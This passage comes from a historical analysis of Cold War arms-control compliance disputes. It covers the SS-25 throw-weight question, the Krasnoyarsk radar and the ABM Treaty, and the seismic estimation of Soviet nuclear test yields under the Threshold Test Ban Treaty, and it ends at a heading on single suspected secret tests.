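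The accusation was therefore very probably right about the missile. An honest mistake is also hard to believe, because Soviet engineers, unlike American analysts, could look up what the SS-13 carried. Most likely, Moscow had two missiles in development, was allowed only one, and chose as its baseline the old missile that outsiders were least able to measure. Moscow may have had a sincere argument about how to count the throw-weight, but it never published one that others could test.

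### START's definition of a new type

START's annex of definitions compares a missile with each type that the parties have already declared. It is a new type if it differs in at least one of these respects:

| Property | SALT II | START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages, or propellant of any stage | Any change | Any change |
| Launch-weight | More than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
| Length | More than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more, for the first stage or for the missile without its front section |
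| Diameter | More than 5 per cent, at the widest point | 5 per cent or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 per cent | An increase of 21 per cent or more, together with a change of 5 per cent or more in the length of the first stage |

The wider margins left more room for measurement error, and the declared data gave both sides the same starting values. For later missiles, the State Department's *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* required two flight tests announced in advance, so the other side could prepare to observe them. If the parties disputed a throw-weight, the notified value stood until their joint commission resolved the dispute.

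A change in throw-weight alone also no longer made a missile a new type. Under this part of the definition, even the 67 per cent increase from the SS-13 to the SS-25 would not have been enough to make the SS-25 new unless the first stage had also changed in length by at least 5 per cent. Inspectors can measure the length of a stage on the ground, whereas analysts have to infer throw-weight from a flight.

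## The Krasnoyarsk radar and an exemption based on purpose

The SS-25 dispute depended on weights that only Soviet engineers could look up, but American satellites could photograph almost everything relevant about the large radar north of Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, including its site and the tilt of its antennas. The two governments disagreed about the radar's purpose. The ABM Treaty prohibited it if it was meant to warn of a missile attack but allowed it if it was meant to track objects in space.

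### One kind of radar, several uses

Article VI(b) of the treaty barred each side from deploying any more early-warning radars except "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". The State Department's *The Secretary’s Meeting with Shevardnadze* records that Secretary of State George Shultz explained the reason to Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze in September 1988. A nationwide missile defence needs large radars in the interior to track incoming warheads and direct interceptors at them, a task called battle management. Such radars take years to build, so banning them gives each side years of notice if the other decides to break out of the treaty.

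Agreed Statement F limited the "potential" of phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning a dish. Potential meant the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres, and it could not exceed three million except in radars that other parts of the treaty allowed. The statement also exempted radars for tracking objects in outer space and radars used as national technical means of verification. A radar built for either purpose could stand anywhere and face in any direction.

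The negotiators had therefore set a numerical limit on a radar's size but no test for its purpose. The limit was easy to reach. The transmitting antenna of the type built at Krasnoyarsk measured about 30 by 40 metres, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), so an average power of 2,500 watts would have been enough (3,000,000 watt-square metres ÷ 1,200 square metres). Whether a radar this large was legal in the Soviet interior depended entirely on its purpose.

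As in the SA-5 dispute, purpose was hard to establish because a radar works in much the same way whatever it tracks. Only an object's path shows whether it is an orbiting satellite or an incoming warhead. The Soviet Union also combined space surveillance with early warning. Its first early-warning radars were modified space-surveillance radars, and it operated closely related radars for both purposes at two sites, in Kazakhstan and near Irkutsk. A plan drafted in 1972 called for early-warning radars to help track objects in orbit as well.

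A rule based on location is much easier to apply than one based on purpose. At the same meeting in 1988, the Americans complained that the Soviet Union had moved parts of an ABM radar from a test range to Gomel, in Belarus. The treaty allowed such radars only in certain places, so Colin Powell, Reagan's national security adviser, could say that the radar's purpose did not matter. Shevardnadze insisted that the main object was only a van, but conceded that perhaps the Soviets should not have moved it.

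### What the photographs showed

American analysts discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, when it was half built. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report named after a village near the site, estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, and its antennas faced north-east across eastern Siberia. The ABM Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar to be built in that location or to face that direction.

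The Krasnoyarsk radar closely resembled known early-warning radars. Its receiver was 95 metres long and would apparently be 86 metres high, like the one at Pechora in northern Russia. Its transmitter was only 37 metres high, compared with 56 at Pechora, but it matched the transmitter of another new radar, at Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan. Analysts also compared the tilt of its antennas with that of other Soviet radars.

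| Radar | Function, in the American assessment | Tilt of the antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Early warning | 20° |
| Pechora and Sary-Shagan | Early warning | 20° |
| Older satellite-tracking radars | Space tracking | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80°, used together |
| Two older radars near Moscow | Battle management | 25° |
| New radar north of Moscow | Guiding interceptors | 30° |

A 20-degree tilt suits a radar that detects warheads as they rise above the horizon. Satellites can pass directly overhead, so the older tracking radars also had steeper antennas to cover the whole sky.

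The United States raised the matter in the SCC in 1983. Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a leaked secret report to describe the exchange. The American commissioner, Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction until the two sides had resolved the question. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge groundless. He said the radar would track manned spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk and help to verify agreements on the use of space.

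Some of Ellis's objections were weak. He said that the radar could track ballistic missiles, but so could any large radar built to track satellites. His objection to the spacecraft explanation was stronger. A radar of this type covers a sector of about 110 degrees, and both launch sites were to the west, outside that sector. American analysts had concluded that it could not observe the spacecraft entering orbit or landing.

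His best evidence was that the radar would close the last gap in Soviet early-warning coverage. A radar meant only for tracking satellites could have stood almost anywhere, so it would have been a remarkable coincidence for its designers to choose the one direction the warning network did not cover.

In January 1984 the Reagan administration found that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 it dropped the words "almost certainly". The radar's location and orientation were already clear in 1984, so the remaining doubt presumably concerned its purpose. Prominent supporters of arms control agreed with the finding. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) lists Paul Warnke, who had led the SALT II talks under Carter, and Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty, among those who rejected the Soviet explanation.

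### Why the Soviet Union built the radar inland

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to extend its early-warning network. According to Podvig, the planners intended it to cover the north-east, the direction from which American submarines in the Pacific could fire missiles at the Soviet Union.

The fullest first-hand account of how the Soviet Union chose the site comes from Yuri Votintsev, who commanded its missile-defence and space-defence troops from 1967 to 1986. His recollections appear in a Russian book compiled by Pozdeev (2019), *Zona otvetstvennosti* ("Area of Responsibility"). A research institute of the air defence forces had proposed Norilsk, in the Arctic, or Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia. Yakutsk was ruled out because it did not have enough electricity. The management of the Norilsk mining complex promised to help, but building there would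 have cost more because materials and equipment would have had to come by a roundabout sea route.

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, considered the question several times and, with the support of the deputy defence minister for construction, rejected Norilsk and insisted on Yeniseysk, a town near the eventual site. Votintsev was astonished. His own staff had ruled out Yeniseysk at once because a radar there, about 3,000 kilometres from the sea border, would "grossly" violate the ABM Treaty.

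The General Staff answered that they could call the radar a satellite-detection station, OS-3. The label was plausible because the two existing sites with both kinds of radar were called OS-1 and OS-2. When Votintsev's colleagues kept objecting, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov announced at a large meeting that anyone in the air defence forces who spoke against Yeniseysk again would lose his job.

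Krepon quotes a similar account by Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, two Soviet officials who had worked on arms control. They wrote that Ustinov and the General Staff had swayed the decision and that "the economic rationale" had settled it. In September 1989 Shevardnadze also told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union had chosen the site for convenience and to save money.

Cost probably ruled out Norilsk, but Yakutsk had already failed for lack of power, so the common explanation that the General Staff rejected both northern sites because of cost is only partly right. Yakutsk is also hundreds of kilometres from any coast, so a radar there might have raised a similar legal question. Votintsev had a reason to stress his service's objections, since the radar later became an embarrassment, and he did not report what Ogarkov said about money. But his account is consistent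 with the other two accounts, and the support of the minister responsible for construction suggests that building costs mattered.

Building inland also reduced the radar's warning time. A radar cannot detect anything below its horizon, and the Earth's curvature hides more of the sky with distance. If d is the distance along the ground and R the Earth's radius, the lowest visible height is

h = R × (1 / cos(d / R) − 1)

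with the angle d / R in radians. At 3,000 kilometres, this gives almost 800 kilometres. A missile crossing the coast below that height would have remained invisible until it came closer. The secret American report estimated that a legal site on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes of warning.

Soviet officials also admitted the violation among themselves. Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note of 24 December that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b). He explained that its antenna faced inwards to cover the north-east, from which missiles might come. He added that the Soviet Union had repeatedly told the Americans that the radar was for monitoring space, which they disputed.

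The space-tracking explanation had some basis. Podvig thinks the radar would certainly have tracked satellites as well, but other Soviet early-warning radars did too. If that had been enough for the exemption, either side could have put an early-warning radar anywhere, and Article VI(b) would have restricted nothing. The exemption makes sense only for radars whose main purpose was to track objects in space, and this radar's main purpose was early warning.

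The American accusation was correct. The radar violated the treaty, and senior Soviet officers knew before construction began that it would.

### From denial to admission

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress and several of their aides tour the unfinished radar. The visitors found the workmanship shoddy. An editorial in the Los Angeles Times, *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, suggested that the Soviets might be using the tour to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. Shultz later told Shevardnadze that the visit had only confirmed what the Americans already knew, that the Soviet Union was building a large phased-array radar there.

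Two months later, Shevardnadze and other senior officials advised the party leadership on the dispute in a memorandum, Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze and colleagues (1987), *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed mothballing the radar if the United States did the same with its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. They also suggested offering to stop work at Krasnoyarsk for more than a year in return for similar restraint in Britain and talks about the American radars. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar's equipment if it and the United States agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

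They did not argue that the radar was legal. They wrote that all "other" American accusations were untrue, including the charge that the Soviet Union was laying the foundation for a nationwide missile defence. The word "other" is striking in a document where "violations" appears in quotation marks, though it is not an admission about Krasnoyarsk.

In 1988, officials in Washington debated whether to call the radar a material breach, a violation that allows the other party to suspend or end a treaty. The two governments had to review the ABM Treaty by 2 October. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, which Powell sent to Reagan before a meeting on 6 July, set out the arguments. Officials agreed that the restriction on large radars was essential to the treaty because it provided warning of a nationwide defence. Most thought the radar was a material breach, since the work already done had reduced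 that warning time. Others thought the grounds were too weak, because the United States had known about the radar for years and the Soviet Union now claimed to have stopped construction and had hinted that it might dismantle the radar.

Supporters of a declaration said it was the only honest course. They argued that if the United States would not act on so clear a case, later administrations would be unlikely to act on a less obvious one. Twenty senators, including Robert Dole and John McCain, urged Reagan to make the declaration at the review.

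The practical objection to declaring a material breach was that nobody had proposed using the right to suspend the treaty. The United States could already respond to the violation in any way the treaty allowed, and no agency wanted to go further. Some officials feared that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing would look weak. The declaration might also look like a first step towards leaving the treaty, and lead Congress to pass laws to keep the country in it.

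Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop missile defences, in 1983, a few months before the radar's discovery. In 1985 his administration had adopted a broader reading of the treaty that would have allowed more testing of such defences, as Podvig (2000) recounts in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*. Some critics suspected that the administration was using Soviet violations as an excuse to change the treaty, but the charge about Krasnoyarsk was true whether or not they were right.

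When Shultz and Shevardnadze met in September 1988, the United States had not declared a material breach. Mikhail Gorbachev had just offered to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze asked why anyone would destroy a radar that scientists could use. Shultz answered that the Soviet Union could easily convert it back, so the problem would remain if any significant part of the radar survived.

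The offer revealed another weakness of a rule based on purpose. A government can change a radar's declared purpose in a day without changing the radar's capabilities. The United States therefore sought physical changes. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz that the Soviet Union should destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but could keep the power supply and other support structures. They wanted to remove the early-warning capability and restore the years of notice the United States would have if the Soviet Union began work on such a radar again.

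Shevardnadze told Baker in September 1989 that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which he compared in size to the Egyptian pyramids, was an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters". But Katayev had stated plainly in 1986 that the radar violated the treaty, and Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 memorandum, so the delay had more to do with the consequences of admitting the violation than with doubt about the facts.

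### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviet countercharge concerned two sites where the United States had operated early-warning radars before 1972. At Thule it had replaced the old equipment with a large phased-array radar, and it was doing the same at Fylingdales. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet diplomat, argued in 1988 that none of the five radars at these sites in 1972 were phased arrays and that the new ones far exceeded the limit of three million. He said the United States could legally have built them on its own coast, but not in Greenland or Britain.

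Shultz and Powell replied that the treaty had "grandfathered" the two sites, exempting what was already there, and that it allowed the United States to modernise the radars. Shevardnadze accepted that modernisation was legal but denied that it covered a new kind of radar.

The countercharge had some merit. Article VI(b) applied only to radars deployed "in the future", so the old radars were exempt, but it was not clear that their replacements were. A new phased array in a new building is arguably a new radar, and Greenland and Britain are not on the periphery of American national territory. The Soviet leaders weakened their argument slightly in the 1987 memorandum by writing that Article VI forbade phased-array warning radars abroad. The article does not mention phased arrays, which come under Agreed Statement F.

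The American reading was also reasonable. Both governments knew in 1972 that the United States relied on these sites for early warning, and the new radars had the same task. They were also far from the United States, as Shultz pointed out, so they were much less useful in preparing for a nationwide defence than a radar in the American interior would have been.

Both sides knew what the United States was building at Thule, but they disagreed about whether it counted as modernisation. At Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had given a false account of the radar's main purpose. The cases were not equivalent, and an American violation at Thule would not have made the Soviet one legal. But the United States handled the complaint poorly. Shevardnadze offered to drop the matter if Soviet experts could visit Thule and found no violation. Shultz replied that "what you see is not as important as what we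 say". He meant that a visit could not settle a legal question, but his government had used the visit to Krasnoyarsk as confirmation of its own charge.

### Missile defence and plans to leave the treaty

American critics also claimed that the Soviet Union had built the radar for battle management in a nationwide missile defence. The twenty senators said its power was about ten times that of each radar the United States had planned in 1969 for its own nationwide defence. They also argued that its inland site was close to Soviet missile fields and that Moscow would not have given up six minutes of warning without a military reason.

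American officials disagreed about the radar's purpose. Photographic analysts concluded in January 1984 that it was for early warning, and the subtitle of the CIA's *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986) refers to closing the final gap in ballistic missile coverage. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, had described a debate over how suitable the radar was for missile defence, since it was a large fixed target and nuclear explosions might disrupt its signals. Richard Perle of the Defense Department considered such radars "the foundation" of any territorial defence. Lawrence Gershwin of the CIA took a middle position. He said the radar could pass its tracking data to other radars that guided interceptors, but that this did not prove the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide system.

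The radar's wavelength also made it a poor choice for battle management. The width of a radar beam, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Podvig gives a wavelength of 1.5 to 2 metres and a receiving antenna 80 metres wide, so the beam would have been about 19 to 25 kilometres wide at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. The new missile-defence radar near Moscow used a wavelength of about one centimetre and a receiving antenna 16 metres wide, which gives a beam about 0.6 kilometres wide at the same distance. Engineers can locate a target more precisely than the width of the beam, but the difference between the two radars is still large. The Krasnoyarsk radar could have directed other radars to a target, but it was badly suited to guiding interceptors.

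Russian accounts support the same conclusion. Gavrilin, a veteran of the Soviet programme, lists the radar under early warning in his history *Epokha «klassicheskoi» raketno-kosmicheskoi oborony* (2008). He also writes that Soviet officials rejected several designs for a nationwide defence in 1967 because the technology was not good enough. Votintsev recalled that his troops had no effective weapon against ballistic missiles in the mid-1970s, which was one reason for concentrating on early warning instead. Both men were recalling work they were proud of, but neither had an obvious reason to invent failures. By 2017, fifteen years after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia was testing a new early-warning radar outside Yeniseysk to cover the same gap, according to Sputnik News' *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017).

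The claim that the radar was built for a nationwide defence was therefore probably wrong, although the radar could have helped such a defence. In their argument about the lost warning time, the senators overlooked the possibility that the General Staff had accepted the loss because building in Norilsk was expensive and difficult.

Some accusers went further and thought the Soviet Union planned to abandon the treaty. An unnamed American expert told Gertz that the discovery "signalled the beginning of the end" of the treaty's limits on the Soviet Union. The General Staff's conduct does not fit such a plan well. They found a label that might make the radar look legal, which would have been less useful if they expected to leave the treaty soon. The 1987 offer to give up the radar in return for ten more years of the treaty is weaker evidence against such a plan, because Gorbachev's government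 had not made the 1979 decision.

The United States still had good reason to worry, because a large radar in the interior would have shortened its warning of a Soviet breakout whatever the builders intended. American analysts noticed the radar only after at least two years of construction, when the outside of the buildings was due to be complete by 1986, so they had already missed much of the notice that the treaty was supposed to give them. The evidence suggests that Soviet officials deliberately violated the treaty to save money and trouble, thinking they could pass the radar off as something else.

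## Soviet test yields and a biased measuring scale

The January 1984 report that accused the Soviet Union over the Krasnoyarsk radar also said the Soviets had probably tested nuclear weapons above the permitted size. The evidence for the testing charge was much weaker. American officials estimated the size of Soviet explosions using a scale developed largely in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the seismic signal, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were.

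Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. Its limit of 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT or about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, took effect on 31 March 1976. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the figure because the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the American weapons programme than with verification.

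An explosion this large is easy to detect and to tell from an earthquake, so the only real question was its yield. The treaty's protocol would have helped to answer it by requiring each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests for each geologically distinct testing area. But the Senate withheld its consent, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields well enough. The data that might have improved those measurements therefore did not arrive until June 1988.

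### From a seismogram to a yield

The first seismic waves to arrive from an explosion are P waves, which compress and stretch rock much as sound does air. They travel deep through the Earth and reach stations thousands of kilometres away. From the first few seconds of the recording, seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude, written mb:

mb = log₁₀(A / T) + B

A is the size of the ground movement in nanometres, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. Seismologists average the results from many stations and then convert magnitude into yield with a second formula:

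mb = a + b × log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. The constant a is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and b determines how quickly magnitude rises with yield. Estimating them requires data from explosions of known yield. The United States derived its constants from its own tests and from French tests in the Sahara, and kept the values secret.

Published constants show how much the choice matters. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada, and 4.45 and 0.75 for the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. Suppose that a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. The two formulas give:

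Nevada: Y = 10^((6.1 − 3.92) / 0.81) ≈ 490 kilotons

Semipalatinsk: Y = 10^((6.1 − 4.45) / 0.75) ≈ 160 kilotons

At 150 kilotons, the two formulas differ by about 0.4 magnitude units. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 units changes the estimated yield by about a third. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would therefore report a test near the limit as more than three times the limit.

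### Why the constants differ

The difference comes mainly from the upper mantle, the layer of rock beneath the crust. Tectonic plate movement is still deforming the region that includes Nevada, and the mantle there is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Eastern Kazakhstan is geologically old and stable, and its cold, solid rock absorbs less of it, so an explosion there produces a larger signal at distant stations than an equal explosion in Nevada. Seismologists call this difference in magnitude the bias between the two sites.

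American officials had a warning well before the treaty that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. In 1965 the United States exploded a device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but the formula gave 300.

Seismologists could also estimate the bias without visiting the Soviet site. Some seismic waves travel along the Earth's surface or within the crust and largely miss the hot mantle. If two explosions produce equal surface waves but unequal P waves, the mantle has probably weakened one set of P waves. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that this comparison gave a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 units between the Nevada and Soviet sites. Measurements of heat flow and electrical conductivity also pointed to hot rock under the western United States. An explosion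 can distort the surface waves by releasing stress already stored in the rock, but seismologists could detect this and partly correct for it.

### How a constant error resembles repeated cheating

Random error makes some tests look larger than they were and others smaller. In the 1980s American officials usually described their yield estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would fall between half and twice the estimate 95 per cent of the time. Even if a state obeyed the limit, some of its tests could therefore appear to exceed it by a wide margin. If it tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one estimate would be 225 kilotons or more.

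Random error gives a cheat little protection, however. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a 300-kiloton test, at twice the limit, had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or lower, and that three such tests had about one chance in 64,000 of all being measured that low. In 1987 a Defense Department official, Robert Barker, told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300, which made it sound as if the uncertainty would allow testing at twice the limit.

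Unlike random error, bias pushes every estimate in the same direction, so averaging readings from more stations does not reduce it. If the bias is upward, each further test near the limit adds another apparent breach, and the pattern looks more convincing although the evidence is no better. Analysts therefore could not tell from the number of high readings whether the Soviet Union was cheating or the formula was wrong. They needed independent evidence about the bias.

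### The American corrections

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for bias, but they recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet yields.

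This was a defensible choice for military planners, who may prefer to overestimate an opponent's weapons, but it made compliance judgments more likely to end in an accusation. With the published constants, the estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk is about 470 kilotons without a bias correction, and about 265 kilotons when half the bias is corrected.

The government increased the correction several times as evidence accumulated. According to *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (Gordon, 1986), the CIA adopted a new method in January 1986 that lowered estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 per cent. Outside experts commissioned by the Air Force and a Pentagon research agency had suggested a change. Richard Perle of the Defense Department opposed it, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests. Some tests still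 appeared to exceed the limit under the new method, but seismologists generally thought the excess was within the margin of error.

Critics of the treaty saw the corrections as a way to avoid a confrontation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any assumption about bias an educated guess. It wrote that Carter had introduced such an assumption rather than challenge Moscow directly, although his administration had protested. Its better argument did not depend on knowing the bias, because analysts can compare Soviet tests at one site with one another if the same bias affects them all. The largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan became markedly larger about two years after the limit took effect. If the earlier ones had already been at 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been above it.

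That conclusion depends on the Soviet Union having tested up to the limit from the start. It may instead have begun well below the limit, or moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya. The bias also varied across the Semipalatinsk site. Ringdal (1989) compared an explosion in the south-west of the Shagan River area, where the Soviet Union conducted its larger tests, with one in the north-east, and found a difference of 0.13 units. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) had found a similar gap between the two areas. With the Semipalatinsk formula, a difference of 0.13 units changes the estimated yield by almost half.

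### The "likely violation" and the dissenters

In January 1984 the Reagan administration said the evidence was ambiguous and that it could not reach a definitive conclusion. In the same sentence, reproduced by the Reagan Library, it found that "a number of tests" constituted a likely violation. It repeated the finding in 1985 and in March 1987, after the CIA had changed its method.

By then the agencies were evenly divided over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalled that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the office of the defense secretary believed it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. They disagreed over the size of the bias, and Reagan broke the tie by siding with those that believed a violation was likely.

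Many seismologists outside the government disagreed with him. *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (Sykes, 1987) argued that American estimates were generally too high and that recalculated yields indicated compliance. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed "incorrect claims of Soviet cheating" on the neglect of geological differences. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied the whole distribution of Soviet tests and told the Senate in February 1987 that it was consistent with a limit of 150 kilotons. Their view carries particular weight because the laboratory designs American nuclear weapons and had little reason to make a test limit look successful.

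The Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in May 1988. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many of those appeared to break the limit. The study also printed estimates by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986, in kilotons:

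| Date | P waves alone | Averaged with surface waves |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | No surface-wave estimate |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | No surface-wave estimate |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | No surface-wave estimate |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | No surface-wave estimate |

The six cluster around 150 kilotons, as expected if the Soviet Union was testing up to the limit and respecting it. But Sykes, who also sat on the study's advisory panel, had chosen a bias correction of 0.35 to make the P-wave estimates agree with the surface-wave estimates, so the close agreement between the two columns is not independent confirmation. A correction of 0.25 would have raised the P-wave estimates by about a third.

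Administration witnesses told Congress that the study was flawed, but they supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it. In June 1988 the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the finding by saying the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and "that is why we say that it is likely". This was poor reasoning, because being unable to prove compliance is not evidence of a violation.

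Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing. Both favoured such a ban, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study, so they were not neutral. But they quote Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a ban who had recently left the Pentagon. He wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed the limitations of the administration's preferred measuring technique because time spent on it would postpone tighter restrictions. Scientific caution is enough to explain the low correction of 1977 but explains the 1987 finding less well.

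### The Joint Verification Experiment

Gaffney meant CORRTEX, a technique Reagan wanted to use at Soviet test sites. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how fast it shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from the speed after allowing for the surrounding rock.

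The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. That accuracy depended on careful preparation. Near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between device and cable changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which part of the recording analysts used. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the average estimate was 110 kilotons over a 4.5-millisecond stretch and 60 kilotons over a shorter one. Analysts had to know from earlier tests which stretch to use.

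In 1988 the two governments tried the method in the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The first test was in Nevada, where CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to press reports. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield. The American ambassador to the testing talks insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit. He may well have been right, since 163 is only 16 per cent more than 140. But he was asking others to excuse a high reading as measurement error, which his government had declined to do for Soviet tests.

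The second test, near Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988, was a direct check on the bias. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated its yield from P waves and surface waves, using formulas derived before the experiment. Their estimate of 113 kilotons was very close to the on-site measurements. The published Nevada formula would have put a 113-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk at about 360 kilotons. The result strongly supported those who had argued for a large correction.

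It could not establish the yield of every earlier test, because it covered only one Soviet explosion, in an area where the bias varied. Even the combined seismic estimate had an uncertainty factor of 1.28 at 68 per cent confidence, a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons. The United States also refused to publish the Soviet yield data it had received, although Soviet officials reportedly had no objection.

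More evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Ringdal compared four of them with Norwegian recordings of waves that travel through the crust, and they matched well. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (Howe, Ekström and Richards, 2020) later found that newly measured magnitudes agreed closely with yields that Russia had announced in the early 1990s. These matches alone cannot rule out that Moscow understated every yield by the same proportion. The joint experiment makes that unlikely, because American instruments measured one Soviet explosion at the test site and the existing seismic formulas gave nearly the same yield.

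In February 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence had suggested that some tests exceeded the limit. That September the Senate unanimously approved the treaty, with new provisions for verification.

### The allowance for slight breaches

Even an honest government could have exceeded 150 kilotons, because designers cannot predict exactly how powerful an experimental device will be. The two sides discussed this and recorded an understanding, which officials called the "whoops" clause. The White House sent it to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976. Under it, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, though they would be a cause for concern and either side could ask for consultations.

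The understanding did not define how large a breach could be and still count as slight, but the limits of measurement suggest a practical threshold. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the problem to enforcing a speed limit with a radar gun, where a police officer does not stop a driver for going slightly over. By this analogy, it thought a seismic estimate would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons to show that a violation was likely. Even radiochemical analysis, the most accurate method available to the country conducting a test, had an uncertainty of about 10 per cent, so a government that measured its own explosion at 150 kilotons could not be sure that it had stayed within the limit.

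Some Soviet tests may therefore have exceeded 150 kilotons. The explosion of December 1981 is the most likely in the table to have done so, at an estimated 161 or 176 kilotons, but both figures are compatible with a legal test. If it was that large, it was 7 to 17 per cent over the limit, and it was a violation unless the excess was slight and unintended. Seismologists cannot tell from a seismogram what yield the designers had planned, so a government could in principle have aimed a little high once or twice a year and called it an accident. It would have gained little from so small an excess, and the published evidence does not support the more serious charge of repeated tests far above the limit.

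## Single events suspected to be secret nuclear tests

The Soviet Union tested often and at known sites, so seismologists could compare its explosions with one another and, in 1988, measure one of them at the test site. A secret test may leave only one weak signal, which nobody can repeat. Analysts must then decide whether the signal came from a nuclear explosion before they can estimate the yield.

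Three such signals have led governments to suspect a secret test. A tremor under the Kara Sea in 1997 is now known to have been an earthquake. A flash over the southern oceans in 1979 probably came from a nuclear weapon, though no government has admitted it. The cause of a small event near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 2020 is still unknown.

### How analysts judge a single signal

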